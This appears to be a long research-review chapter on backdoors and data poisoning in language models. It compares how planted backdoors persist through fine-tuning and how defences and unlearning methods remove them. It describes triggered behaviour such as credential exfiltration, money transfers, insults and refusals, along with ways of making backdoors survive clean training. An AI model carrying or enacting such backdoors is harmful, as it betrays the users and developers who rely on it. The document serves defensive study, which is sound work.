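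Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When a cue appeared in the code or task description, the model tried to send a file of credentials to an outside server. To imitate an unsuspecting developer, the researchers then fine-tuned each model for 3,000 steps on 5,000 records of agents successfully fixing software, none of them from tasks used to plant the backdoor. They followed this with 150 steps of reinforcement learning on another 1,600 tasks, rewarding the model for solving them.

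The attack success rate was 100% at the start. After supervised fine-tuning, it was 8% in the smallest model, 20% in the middle one and 7% in the largest. Reinforcement learning then left these rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second test, with the cue placed as early as possible in the agent's work, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each test had only 100 triggered inputs, so the increase may be due to chance, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it would recur. More supervised fine-tuning on the same data lowered the rate in the 7-billion-parameter model further but did not bring it to zero.

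A success rate of 7% is still dangerous in an agent that reads many files. If each appearance of the cue had an independent 7% chance of working, an attacker who placed it in ten files would succeed about half the time. The result for the largest model may not apply to a well-made backdoor, though, because planting this one obviously damaged the model. The share of tasks it solved in a standard software benchmark fell from 33.7% to 6.7%, so a developer would probably have rejected the model.

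Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested three smaller models. Their backdoors made a model refuse to answer sentiment-classification prompts that contained the trigger. They first fine-tuned each model on clean data for the same task, to make the defence as likely as possible to work, and then on mathematics and programming problems mixed with some of the clean sentiment data. The table gives the attack success rate at each stage for three ways of planting the backdoor.

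| Backdoor | Model | At release | After clean data for the same task | After mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple poisoning with rare words | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 70% | under 30% |
| Simple poisoning with rare words | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple poisoning with rare words | LLaMA3.2-1B | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Direct edit of the weights | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 69% | 48% | 51% |
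| Direct edit of the weights | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Direct edit of the weights | LLaMA3.2-1B | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Poisoning optimised to last | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Poisoning optimised to last | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoning optimised to last | LLaMA3.2-1B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Continued fine-tuning on clean data cut the simple backdoor's success rate from 87% to 4% in LLaMA3.2-1B. This is better evidence for the defence than the fall to 0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the backdoor had worked only 46% of the time to begin with. In the smallest model, the simple backdoor still worked 70% of the time after the same treatment. Backdoors planted by editing the model's weights barely faded in the two larger models, though they never worked much more than half the time. Only someone who controls the model can plant a backdoor this way.

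### Why some backdoors last

Zhan and colleagues traced persistence to two properties of the model at release: how strong the backdoor is, and how well its gradient agrees with the clean one. They made variants of one backdoored model that differed mainly in strength. After the same clean fine-tuning, the success rate ranged from 23% for the weakest variants to as much as 95% for the strongest. A developer can't infer this strength from the success rate at release, even if they know the trigger, because the rate is capped at 100% and two backdoors that both reach it may differ greatly in how much further training they withstand.

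In all three of their ordinary backdoored models, the inner product of the two gradients was negative, so the calculation correctly predicted that clean training would weaken the backdoor. They also built versions with backdoors designed to last. After supervised fine-tuning, these backdoors still worked 21%, 74% and 37% of the time in the 3-, 7- and 30-billion-parameter models, compared with 8%, 20% and 7% for the ordinary ones. The inner product was slightly positive in each of these versions, so the calculation predicted that the first clean step would strengthen the backdoor. Over thousands of steps, however, the backdoor weakened. The calculation covers only a small step from the starting point, and the gradients change as training continues.

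Fine-tuning that weakens a backdoor can also weaken the skill the backdoor is attached to, and measures that protect the skill can preserve the backdoor too, as a further experiment by Cui and colleagues shows. They started with the Qwen2.5-1.5B model that had the long-lasting backdoor and varied how they fine-tuned it on mathematics and programming. When they left out sentiment data, the attack success rate fell to 67%, but accuracy on ordinary sentiment questions also fell, from 94% to 81%. When they mixed in clean sentiment data, accuracy was 88% and the attack success rate was 100%. Freezing part of the network kept accuracy at 95% and the attack success rate at 100%, but the model then solved under 10% of the programming problems, compared with 46% when they updated all the weights.

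Fine-tuning on unrelated clean data also does little to remove other backdoors, including the length-triggered one that Wen and colleagues built. A persistent backdoor can still be detected, though. A detector based on internal activations flagged 99% of the triggered inputs to Cui and colleagues' poisoned Qwen2.5-1.5B model, but also 10% of the clean ones.

### A backdoor that grows with training

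Further training can even improve an attack when the attacker wants the training data. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies a malicious supplier who builds a backdoor into a base model, training it to repeat questions from its training data when given a special instruction. A developer then fine-tunes the model on private data and offers it to the public, and the supplier uses the instruction to extract the private questions. From a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, Zhang and colleagues recovered 39.6% of the questions word for word, compared with less than 10% from a model without the backdoor.

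Longer fine-tuning was tested as a defence, using up to 10 epochs. The match between the extracted text and the real questions generally grew closer with more epochs, then levelled off after about seven or eight. This result is weak evidence about backdoors with a fixed response, such as sending a file, because in this attack every additional epoch helps the model memorise the data that the attacker wants.

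Computing the loss on the responses alone should be more useful. Zhang and colleagues attribute the theft to the common practice of computing it on the questions as well, which trains the model to reproduce them. But leaving out the questions may help other attackers, because the targeted errors that Sun and colleagues planted worked less well when the loss also covered the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also tried differential privacy, which limits each example's influence on training and adds random noise. This almost stopped the theft, but it cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 14% to less than 5%.

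### Steering the model with a controlled backdoor

Fine-tuning on ordinary clean data may leave a backdoor intact, so a defender can instead try training that changes how the model responds to triggers in general. *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind GradSentry) does this while fine-tuning on the suspect dataset, so it replaces the ordinary training run rather than following it. The defender plants a harmless backdoor and keeps it switched on whenever the model is in use.

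Suppose a sentiment dataset uses 0 for negative and 1 for positive. The defender adds a known phrase to 20% to 30% of the training examples and relabels them 2 for negative and 3 for positive. After training, the operator adds the phrase to every input and reads the answers 2 and 3 as negative and positive. An attacker's poison may have taught the model to answer 0 whenever a trigger appears, but the defender's phrase steers it towards the new labels. For tasks with free-form answers, the defender puts a fixed prefix before the answer instead of changing a label.

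Zhao and colleagues tested P2P on movie reviews with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B against six attacks, most of which poisoned 2% of the data. Without a defence, each attack worked almost every time. With P2P, success rates ranged from 0.3% to 14%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at around 96%. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary errors, because a classifier with 96% accuracy also gets some reviews wrong without a trigger. With ONION, the filter that deletes surprising words, success rates ranged from 17% to 94%.

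A defender can use P2P without knowing the attacker's trigger or identifying any poisoned examples. However, P2P is designed to override the malicious backdoor, and a low attack success rate with the phrase present doesn't show that the backdoor is gone from the weights. The operator has to add the phrase to every input while the model is in use. Someone who receives the model file without the phrase and the rule for reading the answers would not have the tested protection.

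### Planting a backdoor and then removing it

Huang and colleagues studied a method for models that may already contain a backdoor. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger and response they choose, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The defender hopes this training also removes any unknown backdoor.

Huang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B acting as an agent with tools for office work, banking and everyday tasks. The triggers included locations, languages and a formal style of writing, and the responses included deleting files and transferring money. They excluded any pair of backdoors that shared a trigger or a response, because a real defender would know neither. This left 115 experiments, but in 15 of them the model did not learn the second backdoor, so the percentages below refer to the other 100.

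Planting the second backdoor erased the original in 56% of models, meaning that the original trigger caused the original action less than 5% of the time. Another 19% still recognised the original trigger but almost never carried out the original action. Eight of these 19 models carried out the second backdoor's action at least half the time instead. The original backdoor partly survived in 10% of models and still worked at least half the time in 15%. These are percentages of models, whereas the 7% to 20% that Zhan and colleagues measured after clean fine-tuning are percentages of triggered inputs within a model, so the results aren't directly comparable.

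The next step, training the second backdoor away, removed most of what was left of the original. When Huang and colleagues trained the model to continue the user's task as if the trigger were absent, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they instead trained it to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action, the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. These 40 runs over-represent cases in which the original backdoor had already failed to persist in full, so the defence would probably work less often on a random selection of backdoors.

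When both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, planting the second backdoor either erased the first or redirected it, and the original action never fully persisted. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two backdoors share a step in which the model recognises a type of trigger and chooses what to do, and that the new training overwrites this step. The poisoned examples in their study encouraged this sharing by teaching the model to announce every trigger of a given type with the same phrase, which an attacker has no reason to do. The main experiments also did not compare the method with an equal amount of ordinary clean fine-tuning, so they can't show how much of the 56% was due to the second backdoor.

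An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model contained two to four backdoors, planting a new one erased only 36% of them, though training the new one away afterwards still removed the originals in 19 of 21 cases. Persistence also depended on which model had written the poisoned examples. Huang and colleagues replanted five of the most persistent backdoors using examples from a different model. The replanted backdoors worked just as well at first, but the defensive training now erased four of the five. The researchers also found traces of the old trigger in the middle-layer activations of one cleaned model, even though the model behaved normally.

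### Unlearning poisoned examples once they are known

A developer may later learn which examples were malicious, for example because a supplier admits to a breach. They could then use those examples as the forget set for an unlearning procedure. If unlearning worked as intended, it would remove the backdoor along with the data.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models, and gave each method every poisoned example. The attacks lowered overall accuracy, caused errors on chosen images or planted a backdoor in a sentiment classifier. No method undid all the attacks, even with a fairly large computing budget, and a method that worked on one task could fail on another.

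They also devised a poison that does no harm but is easy to trace. They add random noise ξ to some training inputs and keep a record of it. After training and unlearning, they compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the clean version of each input and compare it with the noise:

trace = (g · ξ) / (ε × length of g)

Here ε is the scale of the noise. If the model does not depend on the noise, the traces average about zero. A higher average means that the poisoned examples still influence the model, even if its accuracy is normal. This is a stricter test than a backdoor's success rate, because a model could stop misbehaving and still fail it. This negative result is therefore compatible with Thota and Nilizadeh's finding that reverse training removed most of the poisoned behaviour.

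Reverse training, also called gradient ascent, can redirect a backdoor to another wrong label instead of removing it. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) explain this in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* using the gradient of a classifier's loss. Suppose a news story about sport contains the trigger, and the poisoned model gives a probability of 0.90 to the attacker's label, "business", 0.08 to "world" and 0.02 to "sport". Raising the loss on "business" pushes its score down in proportion to 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, and pushes the scores of "world" and "sport" up in proportion to 0.08 and 0.02. "World" gains most because it was already the more likely of the two, so the model may end up giving that label to stories with the trigger. The attack success rate would then fall to zero, because the model no longer gives the attacker's label, but the trigger would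 still cause errors.

Their alternative copies each clean text, inserts the trigger into the copy, and trains the model to respond to both in the same way. They compared it with three other unlearning methods in 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, all in text classification. They measured accuracy on triggered inputs and the gap between it and the accuracy of a model trained only on clean data. Their method did better than the best competitor in 30 combinations. In one of its worst results, accuracy on triggered inputs was 46.8%, against 78.5% for the clean model. The method also has to estimate the trigger from examples that a filter has flagged, so the filter's mistakes carry over into its estimate.

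A developer will rarely have the complete list of poisoned examples that Pawelczyk and colleagues supplied. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which an attacker manipulated 1% of the training data and the defender knew 80% of the manipulated examples. Even retraining from scratch without the known examples did not remove the harm. This fits the finding that an attack's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples. If a developer removes 80% of 250 poisoned examples, 50 remain, which is about the number at which the backdoor of Souly and colleagues began to work reliably in GPT-3.5-turbo. Yet one unlearning method removed one simple backdoor when given only 10% of the manipulated data. Unlike retraining, this method could weaken the backdoor itself, so it did not need every example that had contributed to the backdoor.

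The type and amount of poison also matter. *MUBox* (2025) compares unlearning methods on image classifiers and finds that their success varies greatly between attacks. When the number of mislabelled images to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method no longer maintained the model's ordinary accuracy.

### What each method requires

The methods differ most in how much the defender has to know about the attack. The amounts of data and training below are those the researchers used, and smaller amounts might also work.

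| Method | Clean data | Training | Knowledge of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued fine-tuning (Zhan and colleagues) | 5,000 records of agents completing tasks | 3,000 steps | None |
| P2P | No separate clean set in the basic procedure | Three epochs with LoRA, in place of the ordinary run | None |
| Planting and removing a second backdoor (Huang and colleagues) | Normal examples, mixed equally with the planted ones | Two rounds of two epochs, on one data-centre GPU | None |
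| Unlearning (Pawelczyk and colleagues) | Depends on the method | Meant to cost less than retraining | Every poisoned example |
| Training on texts with and without the trigger (Chapagain and colleagues) | Several thousand labelled texts | 10 epochs | An estimate of the trigger |
| Retraining without the poison | The rest of the original data | The whole training run again | Nearly every poisoned example |

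If the poison arrived during fine-tuning, a developer who still has the original base model can retrain by repeating only the fine-tuning. For one of Thota and Nilizadeh's models, this took only slightly longer than reverse training. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that unlearning methods currently offer little advantage over retraining. Repeating the fine-tuning doesn't help if the base model contains the backdoor, and a developer in that position is also unlikely to have a list of poisoned examples.

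The remaining methods require no knowledge of the attack, and the developer can't check their results directly. A developer who plants a second backdoor can test whether that one is gone, but the original may respond differently. In three of the runs by Huang and colleagues in which the model learned to refuse, the planted backdoor's success rate fell to zero, but the model still recognised its trigger every time.

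## Differences between model families

When researchers have tested one defence on several model families, it has mostly succeeded or failed on all of them. Models in a family, such as Llama or Qwen, come from one developer and usually share a similar architecture, the same tokeniser and much of their pre-training data. Any of these could affect how a model stores a backdoor and how easily a defence removes it. But the larger gaps reported between families usually have other possible causes, such as the training settings or how strongly the model learned the backdoor.

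### The same defence on three families

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested four defences on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the same LoRA settings for each. They poisoned the data in two ways. Dirty-label poisoning adds a trigger to an example and changes its label, while clean-label poisoning adds the trigger only to examples that already have the label the attacker wants.

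The defence BEEAR searches for changes to the activations that bring out bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. CROW trains the model to keep its activations similar from one layer to the next, on the assumption that a trigger disrupts this similarity. RepGuard is designed to separate backdoor features from ordinary ones, and DeCE changes the training loss. The table shows the attack success rate after each defence, averaged over three datasets and three kinds of trigger.

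| Defence | Dirty-label, Llama | Dirty-label, Gemma | Dirty-label, Qwen | Clean-label, Llama | Clean-label, Gemma | Clean-label, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17% | 14% | 11% | 90% | 88% | 86% |
| CROW | 16% | 13% | 10% | 91% | 89% | 86% |
| RepGuard | 92% | 90% | 87% | 31% | 27% | 22% |
| DeCE | 60% | 56% | 52% | 63% | 61% | 58% |

For three of the four defences, the kind of poison changed the attack success rate by more than 60 points, while the model family never changed it by more than 10. Qwen has the lowest rate throughout, but gaps of a few points in these results are weak evidence about families. The study lists identical starting rates for all three models, which is unlikely for models trained separately, and it gives different ones elsewhere. One Llama backdoor starts at 82.4% in one table and 61.2% in another. RepGuard left it at 80.4%, so the defence either did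 almost nothing or made the attack stronger, depending on which starting rate is correct.

Zeng and colleagues also examined the backdoors with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Among the features that contributed most to dirty-label backdoors, the most common type became active only when a poisoned model received the trigger, whereas the most common type in clean-label backdoors also took part in ordinary processing. Both patterns held for every combination of model, dataset and trigger.

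Their own defence resets suspicious features to the values they have in a reference model. In one clean-label test with a rare-word trigger, the attack success rate after the defence was 24.0% in Gemma, 1.0% in Llama and 2.3% in Qwen when the reference was the original base model. With a cleanly fine-tuned model as the reference, the rates were 1.6%, 0% and 0.5%. Most of the gap between Gemma and the other two models therefore depended on the choice of reference.

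*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested a method much like that of Huang and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The method plants a second backdoor and then trains it away. The original backdoor made the models comply with harmful requests. Applying the method to finished models cut the original backdoor's success rate from between 55% and 93% to 7% or less in all nine combinations of model and trigger type. Simply training the Llama model to refuse harmful requests left the rate between 24% and 88%.

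The side effects differed between families. A helpfulness score out of 10 fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 in Mistral but changed by about 0.2 or less in the other two. Each result comes from a single run with 99 test prompts. In these runs, the defender's backdoor had the same goal as the attacker's. When the goals differed, removing the defender's backdoor barely weakened the attacker's.

The effectiveness of CROW can vary widely on a single model. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zeng and colleagues report an average success rate of 16% for dirty-label backdoors after CROW. Iwahana and colleagues applied CROW to the same model, with different tasks and training settings, and measured 76% to 91%. If one group had used Llama and the other Qwen, readers could easily have mistaken this gap for a difference between model families.

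### Removing one backdoor to weaken others

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether training away one known backdoor also weakens others in the same model. They used two models from each of three families: Qwen3 (1.7 and 8 billion parameters), Llama 3 and Gaperon (both 1 and 8 billion). Gaperon is a French-English family whose developers planted backdoors during pre-training.

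Each model had up to eight backdoors, which switched the output to French or German, made its tone positive or negative, produced one of two fixed sentences, or changed the text to upper or lower case. Each trigger was three unusual words. The researchers planted the backdoors with 50 further steps of training on web text, in which each backdoor made up 1% of the examples. They planted only six in Gaperon because it already had the French and German ones.

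Each backdoor-removal run trained the model for another 20 steps on web text. In 1% of the examples, that backdoor's trigger was inserted and the normal continuation was kept, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. A control run used only clean text, to measure how much the backdoors would fade without the trigger examples.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, although the French trigger never appeared in the training data. Ordinary forgetting can't explain this, because the control run left the backdoors as strong as before. The control result doesn't contradict the fading that Zhan and colleagues measured in Qwen models, because they trained for 3,000 steps and the control run lasted only 20.

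Removing one backdoor did not always weaken the others. Removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors left the French backdoor nearly unchanged, and removing other types hardly weakened the fixed-sentence ones. The fixed-sentence backdoors were also exceptions in the other models. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other, and removing a language backdoor weakened the lower-case one and vice versa, as in Llama. Similar triggers may have helped the removal transfer, since a model could learn to ignore any odd sequence of three words. When the researchers replaced one backdoor's trigger with a row of emoji, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor still weakened the French one.

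To explain which removals transfer, Bouger and colleagues compared the changes inside the models. Suppose a developer removes backdoor A and wants to know whether backdoor B will disappear too. Using text with B's trigger, let aₗ be the average change in the activations of network component l when A is removed, and let bₗ be the change when B itself is removed. The distance between the two removals is

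distance = Σₗ |aₗ − bₗ|

B's remaining success rate tended to be lower when this distance was smaller. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order, was between 0.88 and 0.96 in the Llama and Qwen models but only about 0.70 in the two Gaperon models. This gap may not be a difference between families, because Gaperon's language backdoors came from pre-training, and in the larger model they disappeared at a greater distance than the backdoors added later. Pooling the two groups could lower the correlation. The correlation also depends on how the change in activations is measured. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.90 to 0.73 with a different measure.

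### Five defences on Gemma and Qwen

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared five defences on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*. They trained each model with six backdoors, one at a time, combining three behaviours (insulting the user, refusing harmless requests and putting a secret key into code) with two kinds of trigger. Before any defence, the backdoors' average success rate was above 99% in both families.

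One defence was to continue fine-tuning on 100 clean examples, and another was to do the same with the trigger inserted into each prompt. CROW used the same 100 examples. BD-VAX trains pairs of clean and deliberately backdoored models, compares their weights to find the parts that backdoors change, suppresses those parts and fine-tunes the model on 200 clean examples.

The fifth, NEEDLE, edits the weights directly and requires the defender to know the trigger. It compares the model's average activations with and without the trigger to find a backdoor direction b, scaled to length 1. Deleting this direction outright would also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, because b overlaps with directions involved in refusal. NEEDLE therefore finds four refusal directions, places them in the columns of a matrix R, and calculates the part of b that lies outside them:

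u = b − RRᵀb

It then changes each output matrix W in the selected layers:

new W = W − u(bᵀW) / (length of u)²

NEEDLE edits one layer at a time and corrects for the drift that earlier edits cause. The new matrix adds nothing to the activations along b. Its output along the refusal directions stays the same because u is at right angles to them. In one Gemma test, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by 6 percentage points with this protection and by 14 without it.

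The table averages the results over the six backdoors. Benchmark changes are relative to the backdoored model's score, and changes in harmful responses are in percentage points.

| Defence | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | Benchmark change, Gemma | Benchmark change, Qwen | Harmful responses, Gemma | Harmful responses, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued fine-tuning | 69.3% | 65.4% | +0.8% | +2.0% | +1.4 | −2.4 |
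| Fine-tuning with the trigger | 29.4% | 29.6% | +0.7% | +1.9% | +6.0 | +3.4 |
| CROW | 5.0% | 63.3% | −14.8% | −4.5% | +19.8 | +3.6 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | 27.8% | +1.6% | +3.9% | +6.5 | +1.4 |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% | −0.5% | −0.7% | +4.0 | −3.7 |

NEEDLE also changed the models' predictions on ordinary prompts the least. Its apparent safety gain on Qwen comes from one backdoored model, in which harmful responses fell from 57% to 28%. Across the other five, harmful responses rose by about one percentage point on average.

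Both kinds of fine-tuning had much the same effect in the two families, even on individual backdoors. Continued fine-tuning cut the success rate of the insult backdoors to between 0% and 22.5%, but every other backdoor still worked at least 92% of the time. Fine-tuning with the trigger present almost eliminated the insults and refusals in both families, but the secret-key backdoors still worked 84% to 92% of the time. The clean examples were general instructions, which may be why they did little to remove a backdoor in code.

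BD-VAX was more effective in Qwen against the refusal backdoors and in Gemma against the secret-key backdoors, a difference that the averages in the table don't show. With BD-VAX, the refusal backdoors still worked 72% to 97% of the time in Gemma and 3% to 55% in Qwen. The secret-key backdoors still worked 13% to 30% of the time in Gemma and 33% to 74% in Qwen.

CROW shows by far the largest gap between the two models, but the comparison is confounded. Kim and colleagues ran it in a different 16-bit number format on each model, because the format they used for Qwen caused numerical failures on Gemma. CROW also damaged Gemma much more. In one case, Gemma's score on an instruction-following test fell from 74% to 32%. The same settings may have changed Gemma more overall, which would weaken the backdoor along with the model's other behaviour. A fairer test would adjust CROW until both models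 lost the same amount of ordinary performance, then compare the attack success rates.

NEEDLE's results on the refusal backdoors are a more plausible sign of a real difference. It left them at 0% and 6.5% in Gemma but at 11.5% and 15.5% in Qwen. The backdoor direction overlapped more with the refusal directions in Qwen (0.86, where 1 means it lies entirely within them) than in Gemma (0.62). The greater overlap could make it harder to remove the backdoor while protecting refusals. With only one model from each family, though, the difference could be particular to these two models.

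### What varies along with the family

The strength of the backdoor before the defence is the easiest of these factors to overlook. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) reports that, before any defence, an ordinary backdoor worked 99.0% of the time in Qwen3.5-9B but 1.4% of the time in Gemma4-12B. Someone who looked only at the rate after a defence would conclude that every defence worked on Gemma. Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors with equal starting rates can still differ in strength.

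A defence can also lower the attack success rate by damaging the model. Li and colleagues tested a defence that sets selected weights to zero. It left a backdoor almost unchanged in all six Llama configurations and noticeably lowered the attack success rate only in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers suspect that this model had become worse at producing any output.

Model size can matter as much as family. Bouger and colleagues found that the smallest model in each of the three families learned both the upper-case and lower-case backdoors poorly, whereas Llama-3.1-8B learned both well. In Cui and colleagues' study, the simple backdoor lasted better in the smaller of the two Qwen models, though it had started out stronger there.

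Kim and colleagues tested model size and training method separately, but only for NEEDLE and one insult backdoor. The final success rate was 3.0% in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.5% in the 12-billion-parameter one. When they planted the backdoor by updating all the weights instead of using LoRA, the rate was 5.0% rather than 3.0% in the smaller Gemma model and stayed at 2.0% in Qwen. These differences are small, but the other four defences may not be equally stable.

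The same learning rate may not affect every model family equally. Bouger and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, removing one backdoor weakened the others more when the learning rate or the share of examples with the trigger was higher. They didn't vary either setting in the other families. Their training on web text also affected general knowledge unevenly. After the 50 training steps that planted the backdoors, the score on a standard test fell from 74.7% to 70.0% in Qwen3-8B and from 63.5% to 62.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, but rose from 43.3% to 50.0% in the larger Gaperon model. Filters can also need different settings for different families, as GradSentry's varying cutoffs showed.

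| Comparison | Similar across families | Differs along with the family |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Size, LoRA, learning rate, poison | Possibly the backdoor's starting strength |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Size, LoRA, learning rate, poison | Starting success rate, by up to 23 points for one trigger type |
| Bouger and colleagues, larger Llama and Qwen models | Size, stage of planting, learning rate | Effect of the same training on the model; Qwen learned one backdoor poorly |
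| Bouger and colleagues, Gaperon against the others | Learning rate, approximate size | Stage at which the language backdoors entered |
| Kim and colleagues, CROW | Size, stage, LoRA, learning rate, starting success rate | Number format and damage to ordinary performance |
| Kim and colleagues, other defences | Size, stage, LoRA, learning rate, starting success rate | For NEEDLE, a correction step adapted to Gemma's architecture |

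The Gaperon and CROW comparisons can't support a claim about model families. The other comparisons can show that a defence works in more than one family, but most include only one model of a given size from each, so they can't show that a whole family is easier or harder to defend. A developer would learn more by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of their own model, confirming that it works, and running the defence alongside a control. An attacker's backdoor might still respond differently to the defence.

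## How unlearning works and how a deletion request can be poisoned

Developers mainly want unlearning so they can delete private, copyrighted or dangerous material from a finished model. Removing known poison is a minor use. Privacy and copyright requests usually come from outside the company, and a hostile requester may be able to supply text chosen to damage the model.

### Why developers want unlearning

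Language models memorise parts of their training data and can reproduce personal details such as social security numbers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, read the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act as requiring companies to delete a user's information from training samples on request. Copyright holders have similar demands. The New York Times, for example, sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training on its articles.

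Developers may also want a model to forget knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer systems. Researchers often test this with WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about such subjects. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a clear trade-off on WMDP between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping general ability. When removing such knowledge, the developer chooses the forget set, so an outsider has less opportunity to poison it.

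Retraining a large model from scratch without the forget set would cost too much, so most methods briefly fine-tune the existing model instead. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that the most realistic case for unlearning is a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. Information about a celebrity is spread over so many documents that it isn't clear what forgetting that person would mean.

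### The common objective

Most fine-tuning methods for unlearning minimise a sum of two terms:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model becomes less likely to reproduce the forget set. The retain loss falls as the model gets better at predicting the retain set, a sample of the data it should remember. The weight λ sets how much the retain loss counts. When Zhang and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 2 in one test, the model forgot better and kept more of its other abilities. Raising it from 2 to 5 made the forgetting worse. They suspect that a moderate retain loss preserves general sentence patterns, so that the forget loss can act on specific facts.

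The methods differ mainly in their forget loss. Gradient difference uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss L, averaged over a set of examples, with a minus sign in front of it for the forget set:

total loss = −L(forget set) + λ × L(retain set)

The first term is the reverse training that Thota and Nilizadeh used to remove known poison. It has no natural stopping point, because the loss on a token can grow without limit as the token's probability approaches zero. For a token with probability p, the training signal on its score is proportional to 1 − p. This signal fades in ordinary training as p rises towards 1, but reverse training lowers p, so the signal approaches full strength even though the model has already stopped producing the token. When Zhang and colleagues used reverse training without a retain loss, the model's general ability soon dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish.

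They designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to slow this down. Its forget loss is

forget loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β), with r = p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the current model gives to the whole response y after the prompt x. The probability p₀(y | x) comes from a frozen copy of the model, made before unlearning and called the reference model. Their ratio r starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. The positive number β controls how soon the training eases off. The gradient equals that of reverse training multiplied by a separate weight for each example:

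weight = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

The weight starts at 1, where NPO behaves exactly like reverse training. Suppose β is 0.1 and a response has 20 tokens. Once the model has halved the probability of every token, r is about one in a million and the weight is 0.4. When each token has a quarter of its original probability, the weight is 0.12, so the example has little further effect on the model. If β is close to zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO stays close to reverse training.

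Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, reverse training moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Most researchers, including those who later attacked NPO, combine it with a retain loss.

"I don't know" training (IDK) doesn't reverse anything. The developer replaces the answers in the forget set with refusals and fine-tunes in the usual way:

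total loss = L(forget questions with "I don't know" answers) + λ × L(retain set)

Maini and colleagues trained models to answer questions about the facts to be forgotten with a refusal, phrased in 100 different ways. This method teaches the model not to state the facts but isn't meant to erase them. It needs a forget set made of questions, so it doesn't suit plain documents. Zhang and colleagues noticed that models trained this way also tend to say they don't know the answers to common-sense questions.

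### How researchers measure forgetting

Maini and colleagues built the TOFU benchmark around 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers written by GPT-4. Because the authors don't exist, a model can only learn about them from this dataset. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them (2, 10 or 20 authors). They test it on the authors it was meant to forget, the remaining invented authors, real authors and general world facts. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

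Testing a model on questions more and less closely related to the forget set shows how far the damage from unlearning spreads. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove 5% of the invented authors from Llama-2-7B, the model got much worse at questions about the other invented authors and somewhat worse at questions about real ones, but its knowledge of the world hardly changed.

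*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on information about 200 famous people that models learned in pre-training. Its 13,131 test items about them are fill-in-the-blank sentences, ordinary questions, and trick questions designed to draw out information that unlearning should have removed. Another 11,379 items test closely related knowledge that the model should keep. Jin and colleagues found that unlearned models produced more of the information they were meant to lose when given fill-in-the-blank sentences and trick questions than when given ordinary questions.

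Both benchmarks score answers by ROUGE-L recall, which compares the model's answer with a reference answer:

ROUGE-L recall = words in the longest shared sequence / words in the reference answer

The shared words must appear in the same order in both answers, but other words may come between them. Suppose the reference is "She was born in Oslo in 1988" and the model answers "She was born in Rome in 1975". Five of the seven reference words match, so the model's answer scores 0.71 although both facts are wrong, while "I don't know" would score zero.

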